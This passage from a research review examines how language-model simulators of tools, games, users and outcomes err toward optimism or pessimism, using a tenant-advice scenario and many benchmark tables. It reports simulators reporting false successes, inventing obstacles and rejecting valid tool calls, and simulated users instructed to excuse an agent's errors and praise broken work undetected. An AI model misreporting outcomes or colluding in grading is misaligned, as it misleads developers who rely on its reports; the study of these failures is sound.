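where V is the variance of the true values and E is the variance of the errors. With standard deviations of 5 points for the plans and 15 for the errors, only 10% of the gain is real. The best of ten plans would look about 24 points better than average but would really be about 2.4 points better. If the errors had a standard deviation of 2 points instead, 86% of the gain would be real. This is roughly the difference between a Diplomacy simulator that must guess the opponents' orders and one that knows them.

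An experiment by Ni and colleagues gives direct evidence that much of the difference between simulated plans was error. They changed the agent's orders in ways that did not affect the next real board. Qwen3-8B still predicted a different board in 59.6% of these cases when it had to guess the opponents' orders, and in 29.4% when it knew them. GPT-6-Sol did worse when it knew them, with its rate rising from 40.4% to 83.3%. This may be partly because it was inconsistent. Its predicted changes varied within 14 of 17 groups of identical prompts.

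Repeated runs would average out this inconsistency, but not the simulator's consistent mistakes. Considering more candidate actions also makes over-optimism more likely, especially for actions that are rare in the training data. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about video models that help robots plan.

Their remedy is to subtract a penalty from a plan's predicted advantage before trusting it. The penalty grows with the model's measured error and with the gap between the actions being compared and those in the training data. In a simulated task where a robot pushes objects around a table, decisions that passed this test had an average regret (the value lost by not choosing the best action) of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. The method would be difficult to apply to housing advice, because a developer would need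 to know how well the simulator's training text covered each plan, which is much harder to measure than a robot's recorded movements.

### Training records full of successes

A simulator can also be optimistic because its training data contains few failures. Robot recordings mostly show people or machines completing a task, since researchers tend to discard failed attempts. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether video models trained on such recordings can predict failure.

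They altered successful actions so that the actions should fail, for example by weakening the robot's grip or making it let go too early, and kept the starting scene the same. Each video model then predicted what would happen, and an automated evaluator checked the video. *Failure preservation* is the percentage of these cases in which the model didn't show a false success. It ranged from 12.8% to 87.2% across 12 model configurations.

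| Video model | Normal tasks completed | Failure preservation |
|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo 2B | 14.0% | 48.7% |
| DreamDojo 2B after robot post-training | 92.0% | 23.1% |
| DreamDojo 14B | 18.0% | 12.8% |
| DreamDojo 14B after robot post-training | 92.0% | 12.8% |
| Wan 2.1 14B | 58.0% | 87.2% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | 100.0% | 35.9% |

Post-training on mostly successful robot recordings made the smaller DreamDojo much better at normal tasks but worse at predicting failure. The larger DreamDojo was already poor at predicting failure and didn't change. Nearly all the scores are multiples of 1/39, which suggests about 39 test cases per model. The smaller model's drop in predicting failure would then be from 19 cases to 9.

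Some of these results are hard to interpret as optimism. Before post-training, the larger DreamDojo completed only 18% of normal tasks, yet it was scored as showing success in 87% of the cases designed to fail. The evaluator compares the videos a model generates for the normal and altered actions. If changing the action has little effect on the model's output, the two videos will look similar whether or not either shows a success. Failure preservation may therefore partly measure how much the action affects the generated video. Yang and colleagues also used basic physics to infer that the altered actions would fail, without running them on a robot.

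A text simulator provides clearer evidence that training on successes alone causes false successes. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 400 calls to software tools in 167 simulated environments. The model received the current state of the environment, the call and the tool's code, and had to predict the tool's message and any changes to the state. The correct answers came from running the code.

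The researchers trained one small model only on calls that had changed something. On the 100 test calls that failed or changed nothing, it predicted the state correctly 96% of the time, but none of its messages were correct. It tended to report success where the tool had returned an error or a simple acknowledgement, so a judge who saw only its messages would have thought that almost every call had worked. A different training mixture, which included 1,000 failed calls and 1,000 that changed nothing, raised the share of correct messages to 78%.

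In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a simulator to predict what a machine learning program will print when run, including any error. They kept failures in its training data, and report that a simulator trained only on clean runs was least accurate on faulty programs, the ones an agent most needs to detect.

Developers rarely know how many failures a language model's pretraining text describes. In the tenant's case, they would need to know whether it includes enough accounts of tenants who withheld rent and were evicted.

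### Invalid actions that go unnoticed

A simulator may also describe the results of an action that the real environment would reject. *Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to imitate software tools, so that an agent can practise before using the real ones. It first checks each tool call. Fixed rules catch syntactic errors, such as a missing argument or text in place of a number. A language model looks for semantic errors, such as giving a stock price tool the name "Apple Inc." when it needs the symbol AAPL.

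In a test, the rules caught every syntactic error, and the language models caught between 63% and 71% of semantic errors. Neither check rejected a correct argument. When an error gets through, Gecko writes a plausible response as if the tool had accepted the call. Similarly, the tenant might apply for a rent reduction at an office that doesn't handle such applications, and a simulator that doesn't know this might still describe the landlord being ordered to reduce the rent.

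This fault seems to have only a small effect on Gecko overall, since removing the checks lowered an agent's accuracy by 1.5%. Gecko also reports separate rates for false successes and false failures. The researchers took GPT-4o attempts with known real outcomes and asked a language model acting as judge whether each attempt had completed its task. The judge saw responses from either the real tools or the simulated ones.

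| Tools | Real successes judged as failures | Real failures judged as successes |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 3.3% | 12.5% |
| Simulated | 8.7% | 12.5% |

Simulating the tools added false failures but no false successes. The false successes came from the judge, which missed one failure in eight even when the tool responses were real.

Whether these errors make an agent look better or worse than it is depends on how often it really succeeds. Let s be its true success rate, f the share of failures judged as successes, and m the share of successes judged as failures. The judge overstates the success rate by

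(1 − s)·f − s·m.

With simulated tools, the gap between the judge's estimate and the true success rate, s, is zero when s is 59%. GPT-4o's true success rate on this benchmark was 61%, so at these error rates the judge's estimate would have been about 60.6%. The same error rates would give an estimate of 28% on harder tasks where only 20% of attempts succeed, and 83% on easy tasks where 90% succeed. The error rates themselves probably change with difficulty, but false successes still matter most when most plans fail.

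### Simulators that reject valid actions

*EnvSimBench* contains several cases of unjustified pessimism. In one, a call added three wildlife sightings to a database, and the real tool accepted all of them. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates recorded within a minute of each other, although they were more than 11 days apart. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5 rejected them because they misjudged valid latitudes as invalid. Two other models accepted the sightings but recorded the wrong details.

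In another case, a call marked a task as completed. The prompt stated that the task was in progress, but DeepSeek replied that it was already complete. Gemini refused the call, citing an unfinished dependency, and MiniMax-M2.7 reported that it couldn't find the task. Neither obstacle existed. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models may have relied on knowledge of how such software usually works, even though they had the code.

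A consequence simulator could make the same kind of mistake about tenancy law. If most of the procedures it has learned require written notice, it might predict that a court will reject a tenant who gave none, even where the law doesn't require it.

These are individual examples, and the paper doesn't report how often models reject valid calls. In its overall results, the simulators made many errors that were neither optimistic nor pessimistic. When a call changed five things at once, GLM-5 wrote the correct message 90% of the time but predicted all the changes correctly only 2% of the time. Some changes were impossible to predict, such as the exact time the tool would run, but models also left out many they could have worked out from the code. An agent that reads only the message would have no sign of a missing change until a later step depended on it.

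On the 20 test calls that actually failed, all seven models correctly predicted that nothing would change. This is weak evidence against optimism, because the models also often predicted no changes for complicated calls that succeeded, and a simulator that always predicted no change would be right about every failure.

Whether a simulator is too optimistic or too pessimistic therefore depends on what it lacks. In Diplomacy, most simulators were too optimistic when they had to imagine the opponents, and too pessimistic when they had the full orders but sometimes produced impossible boards. The rejected tool calls also came with all the necessary information. A developer can give the tenant's simulator the local law but not the landlord's decision, so the simulator might invent legal obstacles and still underestimate the landlord.

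### When an imperfect simulator is still useful

Optimistic simulators can still produce useful training data. Ni and colleagues had DipNet play Diplomacy in a simulator that also simulated the opponents. In the simulator, 72.5% of these games counted as successes, compared with 62.9% in the game engine. The researchers then trained a Qwen3-1.7B player to imitate DipNet's orders in the successful games and tested it from 200 starting boards in the engine.

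| Games used for training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 real | 47.5% |
| 1,000 imagined | 43.0% |
| 1,000 real and 1,000 imagined | 53.5% |
| 2,000 real | 54.0% |
| 2,000 imagined | 47.5% |

Adding 1,000 imagined games helped about as much as adding 1,000 real ones. With 200 test games, each percentage has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the small differences may be due to chance. But players trained on 2,000 imagined games also finished with 0.25 fewer supply centres on average than those trained on 2,000 real ones, with a standard error of 0.11, so replacing all the real games probably makes the players worse.

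The simulator's optimism did limited damage here because DipNet, a competent player, chose every order. The simulator supplied the boards and selected which games to keep. A policy that chose its own moves and received rewards from the simulator would have more opportunity to learn moves that work only in simulation.

The best result came from using the simulator as the starting point for a player. A copy of the simulator trained on 320,000 examples, then trained further on 1,000 real games, succeeded 59.5% of the time, close to DipNet's 61.0% on the same boards. Learning to predict the game seems to have been good preparation for playing it, even though the predictions were often wrong.

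Bad predictions are more harmful when an agent consults them before each move. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in two text games, ALFWorld (household tasks) and ScienceWorld (simple experiments). Its system, WorldEvolver, shows the agent the likely result of its intended action, and the agent can then choose a different one. WorldEvolver also stores the actual results of earlier actions and uses them to improve later predictions.

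In one version, the agent saw every prediction. In another, WorldEvolver withheld its low-confidence predictions. It measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to each token in a prediction. The table shows the percentage of tasks that GPT-5.4-mini completed in at least one of five attempts with each of two methods of prompting the agent to reason, ReAct and ReflAct.

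| Game and prompting method | No predictions | All predictions | Confident predictions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, ReAct | 49.3% | 43.3% | 50.8% |
| ALFWorld, ReflAct | 50.0% | 44.8% | 47.0% |
| ScienceWorld, ReAct | 65.6% | 62.2% | 63.3% |
| ScienceWorld, ReflAct | 60.0% | 62.2% | 63.3% |

In three of the four settings, the agent did better with no predictions than with all of them. Withholding the doubtful predictions improved its results in every setting, but in two settings it still did better with none. The differences are small. In the first row, the agent completed 8 fewer of the 134 tasks when it saw every prediction than when it saw none, and 2 more when the doubtful ones were withheld. The confidence intervals for filtered predictions and no predictions overlap in all four settings.

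The weaker Gemma-4-26B gained more, scoring 1.5 to 7.8 points higher with filtered predictions than with none in all four of its settings. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4-mini could already work out most consequences itself, so the predictions added less. The same might be true when a developer uses one strong model as both assistant and simulator.

Better predictions don't always lead to better decisions. Clearing WorldEvolver's memory before each ScienceWorld run cut its rate of exactly correct predictions from 51.6% to 20.7%. In a separate test, clearing the memory before each task lowered the agent's success rate by only about one percentage point. The agent kept its memory between attempts at the same task, and it could see the actual result of each action and correct its mistakes. A tenant who follows an assistant's plan for responding to an eviction notice has much less room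 to correct mistakes in the plan.

Filtering by confidence can't remove errors that the simulator makes confidently, such as the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues found. The search for the best plan tends to find these errors, because a confidently overrated plan passes the filter and ranks first. Ko and colleagues guard against this in their search for better machine learning programs. Their simulator predicted the wrong output for 22% of programs, so they actually run a program when the simulator's confidence is low. They also run any program whose predicted score would be a new best, however confident the simulator is. Their agent scored up to 22.1% higher on average than one without a simulator, and spent less time running programs.

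For housing advice, a developer could follow the same rule by looking up court records or past cases for the plans the simulator rates highest before training the assistant to recommend them.

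## Comparing simulated users with recorded people

The assistant's training loop requires a model to play the tenant and one to predict what the landlord does. The model playing the tenant, called a *simulated user*, may be easier to help than a real person, which would make the assistant look better than it is. Researchers can test this by having people and models bring the same problems to the same assistant.

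### Customer service with real people

The largest test of this kind used *tau-bench*, an earlier version of the customer service tasks that Advani studied. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play airline and retail customers in 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. They then replaced the people with each of 31 language models. A task counted as a success if the company's database ended in the correct state.

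The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. The table compares people with GPT-4o, a typical simulated user.

| Share of the user's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Containing a politeness marker | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
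| Proposing a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated users also tended to supply names, order numbers and other details early, and seldom complained. In a task about returning an air purifier, the real customer sent fragments such as "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns, while GPT-4o wrote full sentences and finished in three. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated users put the agent in an "easy mode", but they didn't change one behaviour at a time, so their study can't show which of these habits raised the success rate.

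The 77.8% figure is the highest of the 31 simulators, and the typical gap was probably much smaller. For each simulator, the researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and averaged the absolute gap between simulated and human success across the levels. This calibration error was below 0.13 for 20 of the 31 simulators. Two groups of people doing the same tasks differed by 0.081 on average, so much of a typical simulator's error could be ordinary variation between small groups.

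Role-play may also account for some of the gap, because a participant who misreads the instructions and asks for the wrong refund lowers the agent's score. In a similar study, discussed below, researchers blamed the user for 62% of failed conversations with people and 40% of those with simulated users. A tenant asking about their own flat has no script to misread, though they may leave out an important fact.

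Simulated users can also rate an assistant more favorably than people do. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations as the participants and scored the agent's human-likeness 1.11 points higher on a three-point scale. It also reported greater willingness to use the agent again, but was slightly less likely than the participants to mark the task as completed.

Making a simulated user sound more human doesn't necessarily fix its effect on success rates. On 50 of the tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. Four models that developers had fine-tuned to behave like users or people erred in the opposite direction, producing success rates below the human 63.6%. The researchers attribute this to the models' trouble following the role-play instructions,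 so a low success rate doesn't show that a simulated user is realistic.

The gap between simulated users and real people may be small when the user has little to do. In a test of a robot that fetches objects, *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) reports that the robot succeeded in 27 of 50 tasks when a real person answered its questions and 29 when Gemini did. The person's replies averaged 4 words, and Gemini's averaged 30.

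### Hard tasks, easy tasks and different speakers

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated users could also make an agent look worse. GPT-4o played both agent and customer in *tau-bench*'s retail tasks, five times per task. The researchers then chose three tasks for each number of successes, from zero to five, and gave these 18 tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

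On the tasks where the agent had never succeeded with the simulated user, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with American participants. On those where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. The simulation therefore underestimated the agent on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. Across all 18 tasks, the agent scored 50.0% with the simulated user and 45.2% with Americans, a much smaller gap than in either of those groups.

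The method of choosing tasks probably exaggerates the result for the hardest ones. A task that succeeds 20% of the time will still fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some tasks at the lowest level were there through bad luck. If every true success rate were equally common beforehand, a task with k successes in five runs would have an expected rate of

(k + 1)/7.

That is 14% for tasks with no successes and 57% for those with three. On this assumption, bad luck explains nearly half of the underestimate on the hardest tasks but very little of the overestimate on moderate ones. Each level has only three tasks, so one unusual task could also affect the result. When Seshadri and colleagues reran the simulation with a less polite customer, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level. They attribute this to the new prompt, but five more runs with the old prompt would also have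 moved some tasks.

The simulated user was also more accurate for some groups than for others. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who spoke Standard American English, almost exactly the simulated rate. With Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English, it succeeded 39.4% of the time, so the simulation overstated its success rate by 11 points. Among speakers of that dialect aged 55 and over, the rate was 33.4%, though only 22 participants were in this group. A developer who looked only at the average would miss that the agent served some people much worse than others.

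### Customers who lose interest

Participants in these studies had a goal from the researchers, so they had little reason to change their minds. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) studied people who were free to leave. It used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, mostly parents looking for a partner for an adult child. Payment records show that 793 customers bought the service.

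Chen gave a model the start of a real conversation and had it write the customer's next message. A second model then rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). When Claude simulated the customer, its messages scored 0.09 points higher than the real ones for eventual buyers and 0.40 points higher for eventual non-buyers. Among non-buyers, 13.5% of simulated messages showed resistance, compared with 25.1% of real ones, and 40.1% showed the customer considering a purchase, compared with 21.9%. In one conversation, the real parent wrote "Busy", while the simulated parent asked the price. The results were almost the same when DeepSeek simulated the customer.

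The simulated customers' error depended on what the agent had just done, which is worse than uniform politeness because uniform politeness would leave the ranking of sales tactics unchanged. After a neutral question, 3.5% of real customers and 4.7% of simulated ones were considering a purchase. After a sales pitch, the figures were 45.3% and 75.2%. The apparent advantage of pitching over asking was therefore 71 percentage points with simulated customers, compared with 42 with real ones. An agent trained with these simulated customers would learn to pitch too often, including to people who were about to leave. The share of non-buyers on the point of deciding didn't change, though, so the study shows that the simulation exaggerated interest, not that it invented sales.

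A simulated tenant might also work through all ten steps of a complaint to the council when a real tenant would give up after the second. The simulation would then overstate compliance and favour demanding advice over simple advice. The earlier section on wording showed that compliance can change a forecast.

Chen also argues that prompting can't fix the problem. When the prompt said that real parents may be bored, impatient or silent, the simulator's responses became much less enthusiastic overall, but the difference between non-buyers and buyers hardly changed. The last column below weights the two groups by their actual sizes.

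| Claude simulator | Non-buyers | Buyers | All customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | +0.40 | +0.09 | +0.31 |
| Told it may lose interest | +0.10 | −0.19 | +0.02 |

However, even a perfect simulator would show a difference between the two groups, because it can't predict with certainty who will eventually buy. Suppose two customers have had identical conversations so far. One now writes "busy" and leaves, while the other asks the price and buys. A perfect simulator would write each reply half the time, so it would seem too interested compared with the first customer and not interested enough compared with the second. The second row of the table has this pattern, with almost no error overall. The instruction may therefore have worked better than Chen concludes.

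The comparison of sales tactics doesn't have this flaw, because it groups the messages by something that happened before them. Repeating it with the instructed simulator would show whether the instruction also corrects the exaggerated response to pitches.

### Users who argue back

Many simulated users argue with the assistant more than people do. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used 1,777 real ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Language models wrote the user's next message, and a judge model decided whether each real or simulated message disputed the assistant's reply or insisted on the user's position.

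| User | Pushback after a challenge | Pushback after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real people | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Real people pushed back more when the assistant disagreed with them, but Luna did not. Sol, Sonnet and Opus did, and their increases were closer to the human one, but they pushed back far too often whether or not the assistant disagreed. The Sonnet and Opus results come from only about 200 conversations. Luna may respond to disagreement more than these results suggest, because it often answered a challenge with "I meant ...", which the judge counted separately from pushback. Huang estimates that counting 30% to 50% of these replies as pushback would cut Luna's shortfall from 12 points to between 5 and 8.

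Luna mostly objected to claims that a judge model considered false. When the assistant endorsed a user's false belief, 12.2% of real users pushed back, compared with 58.1% of Luna's replies. Luna was often disputing a belief held by the user it was supposed to simulate. An assistant that endorses users' false beliefs would therefore get more pushback from Luna than from real users, and so look worse in simulation.

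That protection depends on the simulated user recognizing the error. The model that judged correctness came from Luna's family, so Luna was objecting to statements that a related model also judged false. If the assistant and the model simulating a tenant share the error that tenants may always withhold rent, the simulated tenant has no reason to object. A simulated tenant with accurate legal information may instead reject bad advice that a real tenant would follow, and the simulation will then miss the resulting eviction.

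### Simulated users from the assistant's own family

To show an effect of shared origin, a study must at least vary the simulated user's model family while using a known assistant.

| Study | Assistant | Simulated users | People on the same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 31 models from several families | Yes |
| Seshadri and colleagues, 18 tasks | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Yes |
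| Seshadri and colleagues, 115 tasks | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, Claude, Kimi | No |
| Chen | Not named | Claude, DeepSeek | Yes |
| Huang | ChatGPT models | GPT, Claude | Yes |

These studies give no evidence that simulated users favour an assistant from their own model family. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the average calibration error with the GPT-5.2 agent was 0.125 for OpenAI simulators, 0.118 for Claude and 0.123 for Gemini. The OpenAI average excludes the much older GPT-3.5-turbo, whose error was 0.339. These errors have no sign, so a family that overstates success could have the same average as one that understates it.

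*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) reused 483 of the human conversations to test three other simulated users. With an ordinary prompt, GPT 5.4 Mini missed the human success rate by 9 points, while Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and Llama 3.1 8B each missed it by 21. GPT 5.4 Mini is from the same model family as the agent, but the study tested only one model per family, so differences in ability could explain its greater accuracy.

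In Seshadri and colleagues' larger test, the GPT-4o agent succeeded 67.8% of the time when GPT-4o simulated the customer, 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 did and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. The agent therefore did not do unusually well with a customer simulated by its own model. In Huang's data, two Claude models argued with ChatGPT more than the GPT models did, and a third argued less. The Claude models differed from each other more than the two families consistently differed.

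Checking that a simulated user seems realistic would probably not reveal favouritism. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, told simulated users to excuse one agent's errors and praise its work. Three published sets of tests failed to detect this, and their combined scores were higher for simulated users told to approve broken work. Comparing the simulated users' results with a ranking of the agents based on real users' reactions did reveal the favouritism.

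A better test would pair assistants from two families with simulated users from both. Let S_GC be the success rate of a GPT assistant with a Claude user, and name the other three pairs in the same way. The average advantage of a shared family is

½[(S_GG − S_GC) − (S_CG − S_CC)].

Suppose a GPT assistant succeeds 75% of the time with a GPT user and 70% with a Claude user, while a Claude assistant succeeds 72% of the time with the GPT user and 73% with the Claude user. Same-family pairs then average 74% and mixed pairs 71%, an advantage of 3 points. Differences in the assistants' ability and in how easy each user is to satisfy cancel out, much as they did in Awuni and colleagues' test of judges.

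Zhou and colleagues have run most of this experiment. They repeated the tasks with a Gemini agent and five of the simulators, three from the GPT family and two from Gemini, and the success rates from both sets of runs would be enough for the calculation. But people used only the GPT agent, so researchers would have to recruit people to use the Gemini agent too to find out whether a shared family moves the simulated result away from the human one.

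## Base and instruction-tuned models as simulators

A developer who wants a simulator that differs from the assistant could use the base model the assistant was trained from, which hasn't been trained on raters' preferences. Its pretraining text includes accounts of tenants who lost their homes as well as tenants whose landlords fixed the boiler, so it might predict both kinds of outcome. An instruction-tuned model has been trained to give replies that raters prefer. If raters prefer hopeful replies, this training might make the model's predictions more optimistic as well as its advice.

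The usual theory of reinforcement learning from human feedback shows how this could happen. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) draw on it in *SIMBENCH*, a test of how well models predict human behaviour. Training raises the reward but penalises the model for moving far from its starting point. The ideal result gives each response y a probability

π(y) ∝ π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β),

where π₀ is the starting model's probability, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model gives a repair 60% and an eviction 40%. If the story that ends in a repair earns a reward higher by β, its odds rise from 1.5 to about 4.1, and its probability rises to 80%. If the difference in reward is 2β, the probability rises to 92%.

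Instruction tuning may make a model's replies more optimistic without having the same effect on its simulations, because raters mostly score replies to users and seldom score stories about other people, such as landlords. The cleanest test is to compare a tuned model with the base model it came from, since both have the same pretraining.

### Qwen's scores fell and Llama's rose

Cho and Koshiyama tested eleven such pairs on the *OptimismBench* scenarios. The table gives their Skew score, which mostly measures yes-bias.

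| Model | Base | Tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | −5.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | −15.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | −16.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | +40.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | +25.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | +15.2 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | +53.5 |
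| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | −2.8 |

The score fell in all five Qwen pairs and rose in all four Llama pairs, so post-training doesn't always change it in the same direction. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that Alibaba's rewards for Qwen put more weight on truthfulness and Meta's rewards for Llama put more on helpfulness, but they haven't tested this. Models in one family also have similar post-training, so the nine Qwen and Llama pairs are closer to two or three independent observations than to nine.

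The tuned model's bias score was closer to zero than the base model's in five of the eleven pairs and further away in six. Cho and Koshiyama say that post-training compressed the bias in Qwen and amplified optimism in Llama, but their table only partly supports this. Two of the five Qwen models moved further from zero, and three of the four Llama base models had negative scores, so they had no optimism to amplify.

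The Llama-3.1 base models gave a usable answer only 58% to 63% of the time, and Mistral's base model did so only 10.6% of the time, compared with 100% for Mistral's tuned version. The other base models gave one at least 91% of the time. The prompt contained about 1,000 tokens of instructions and required an answer in a fixed computer-readable format. Post-training teaches models to follow such prompts, so part of the change in score may come from learning to follow the instructions.

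Even with complete answers, a change in Skew couldn't show whether forecasts became more hopeful. Showing that would require each model's average answers about success and about failure.

### Tuned models give less varied answers

There is stronger evidence that post-training makes predictions less varied. Hu and colleagues combined 20 datasets of human responses, including moral dilemmas, risky choices and personality questionnaires. Models had to predict what share of a group chose each option. A perfect prediction scores 100, and giving every option an equal share scores 0. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8.

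For 13 matched pairs of base and tuned models, Hu and colleagues sorted the questions by the *entropy* of the human answers, a measure of disagreement. Their scale runs from 0, when everyone gives the same answer, to 1, when people divide evenly among the options. Where people largely agreed, tuned models beat their base versions by up to 40 points. This advantage shrank steadily as disagreement grew, and above about 0.8 the base models did better.

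With two options, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a split of about 76% to 24%. If 60% of landlords would make the repair and 40% would go to court, the entropy is 0.97, in the range where the base models tended to do better. A tuned simulator would probably be better at predicting whether unpaid rent annoys a landlord, because nearly all landlords react the same way.

However, Hu and colleagues questioned base and tuned models differently. They read a base model's prediction from the probabilities it gave to the answer letters, but asked a tuned model to write out percentages, because tuned models did much worse with the letter method. They split the effect of tuning into a gain of 6.46 points, probably from following instructions better, and a loss of 1.74 points from reduced variety. Some of the gain may come from the different method. Size also matters, since the OLMo-2 base models beat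 their tuned versions at 7 and 13 billion parameters.

Even the best models, all of them tuned, often did worse on questionnaires about manipulativeness and conspiracy beliefs than a baseline that assigns an equal share to each answer. Hu and colleagues link this to safety training, which may stop models from expressing such views. If so, a tuned simulator might underrate the chance that a landlord retaliates or lies in court, a form of optimism that no rater intended. Testing the matched base models on the same questionnaires would help show whether post-training is responsible.

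### Playing a person and estimating a percentage

A model can predict a population's responses in two ways. In *emulation*, it answers as one person many times, and the researcher counts the answers. In *estimation*, it states the percentages directly. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested three matched pairs of models on both tasks, using 59 economic questions from a 2019 Pew Research Center survey. For emulation, each model gave free-text answers as if in an interview, and a language model sorted them into the survey's four options.

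The table shows the average error, which is the share of people whose answers would have to change for the predicted percentages to match the real ones. Predicting an equal share for each option gives an error of 0.271.

| Pair | Base, emulation | Tuned, emulation | Base, estimation | Tuned, estimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
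| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The base models were much better at emulation. The tuned models' answers were 8 to 14 times more similar to one another in their word pairs than the base models' answers were, even though the researchers had turned up the randomness. The tuned models also roughly doubled the real differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans, while the base models shrank those differences to about 70% of their real size. A tuned simulator might similarly show every small landlord making the repair and every large company going to court.

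Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a tuned model is always an assistant imagining someone else, so every character would be filtered through the assistant's personality. They add that post-training may just reduce variety, without any such filtering. The sorting model agreed only moderately with a human expert, so some of the emulation errors may be sorting mistakes.

The two larger tuned models had the lowest errors of all when they estimated, so they evidently had information about how opinions vary that they didn't use when playing individuals. A developer could ask a tuned simulator for the probability of each outcome, draw one at random with those probabilities, and then ask for a story with that ending. Over many runs, the tenant's landlord would make the repair at about the estimated rate, instead of every time. This wouldn't correct a wrong estimate, and it might not suit small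 models, since the 7-billion-parameter Olmo did best as a base model playing individuals.

Step-by-step reasoning doesn't seem to be a good alternative. It lowered GPT-4.1's score on *SIMBENCH* from 34.6 to 33.1 and hardly changed DeepSeek-V3's.

### Exaggerated effects, and a "base model" that isn't one

Too little variety among simulated people can make one course of action look far better than another. Psychologists often report an effect as *Cohen's d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If real people's ratings average 4.0 in one group and 4.5 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1.5, then d is 0.33. Simulated people with the same averages but a standard deviation of 0.3 would produce a d of 1.67.

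In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model, *Chiron*, on the results of some experiments, then compared simulated and real values of d for 25 effects from eight others.

| Model | Average error in d |
|---|---|
| Chiron | 0.224 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Chiron's starting model | 0.798 |
| GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.254 to 3.895 |

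Ye and colleagues call the Qwen model the "base model" and conclude that instruction tuning made the frontier models exaggerate. But it is a base model only in the sense that they built Chiron from it. Qwen's model card lists both pretraining and post-training, and Alibaba Cloud promotes the model for coding assistants and agents. So every model they compared with Chiron had gone through post-training, and these models also differ in size, developer and training data. Heavier post-training may explain the frontier models' larger errors, but this comparison can't separate its effect from the effects of the other differences.

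A few extreme cases could also have inflated the averages. When simulated participants nearly all agree, the spread is close to zero and d becomes very large. With 25 effects, overestimating just one by 66 would account for the whole gap between 1.254 and 3.895. Extreme cases can't be the only reason, though, because the frontier models also did worse on a measure that compares the responses directly.

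All the models that Ye and colleagues compared with Chiron got the direction of an effect right about 80% of the time. Exaggeration, like constant optimism, may therefore do less harm when a judge ranks two pieces of advice than when a developer weighs a benefit against a known drawback.

### Gaps that both versions share

A varied set of outcomes is little use if the simulator gets their rates wrong. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on facts such as how common diabetes is among people of a given age and income, or how many people in a group own their homes. It took the correct figures from ten large American datasets.

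In a comparison of five base models with their tuned versions on 94 tasks, every tuned version did at least as well as its base model overall, although tuning made some DeepSeek and Gemma models worse on particular tasks. This is evidence against the idea that base models represent the world more accurately and that post-training degrades this accuracy. But scores can't go below zero, so two models that both do worse than a trivial guess get the same score even if one is much further off.

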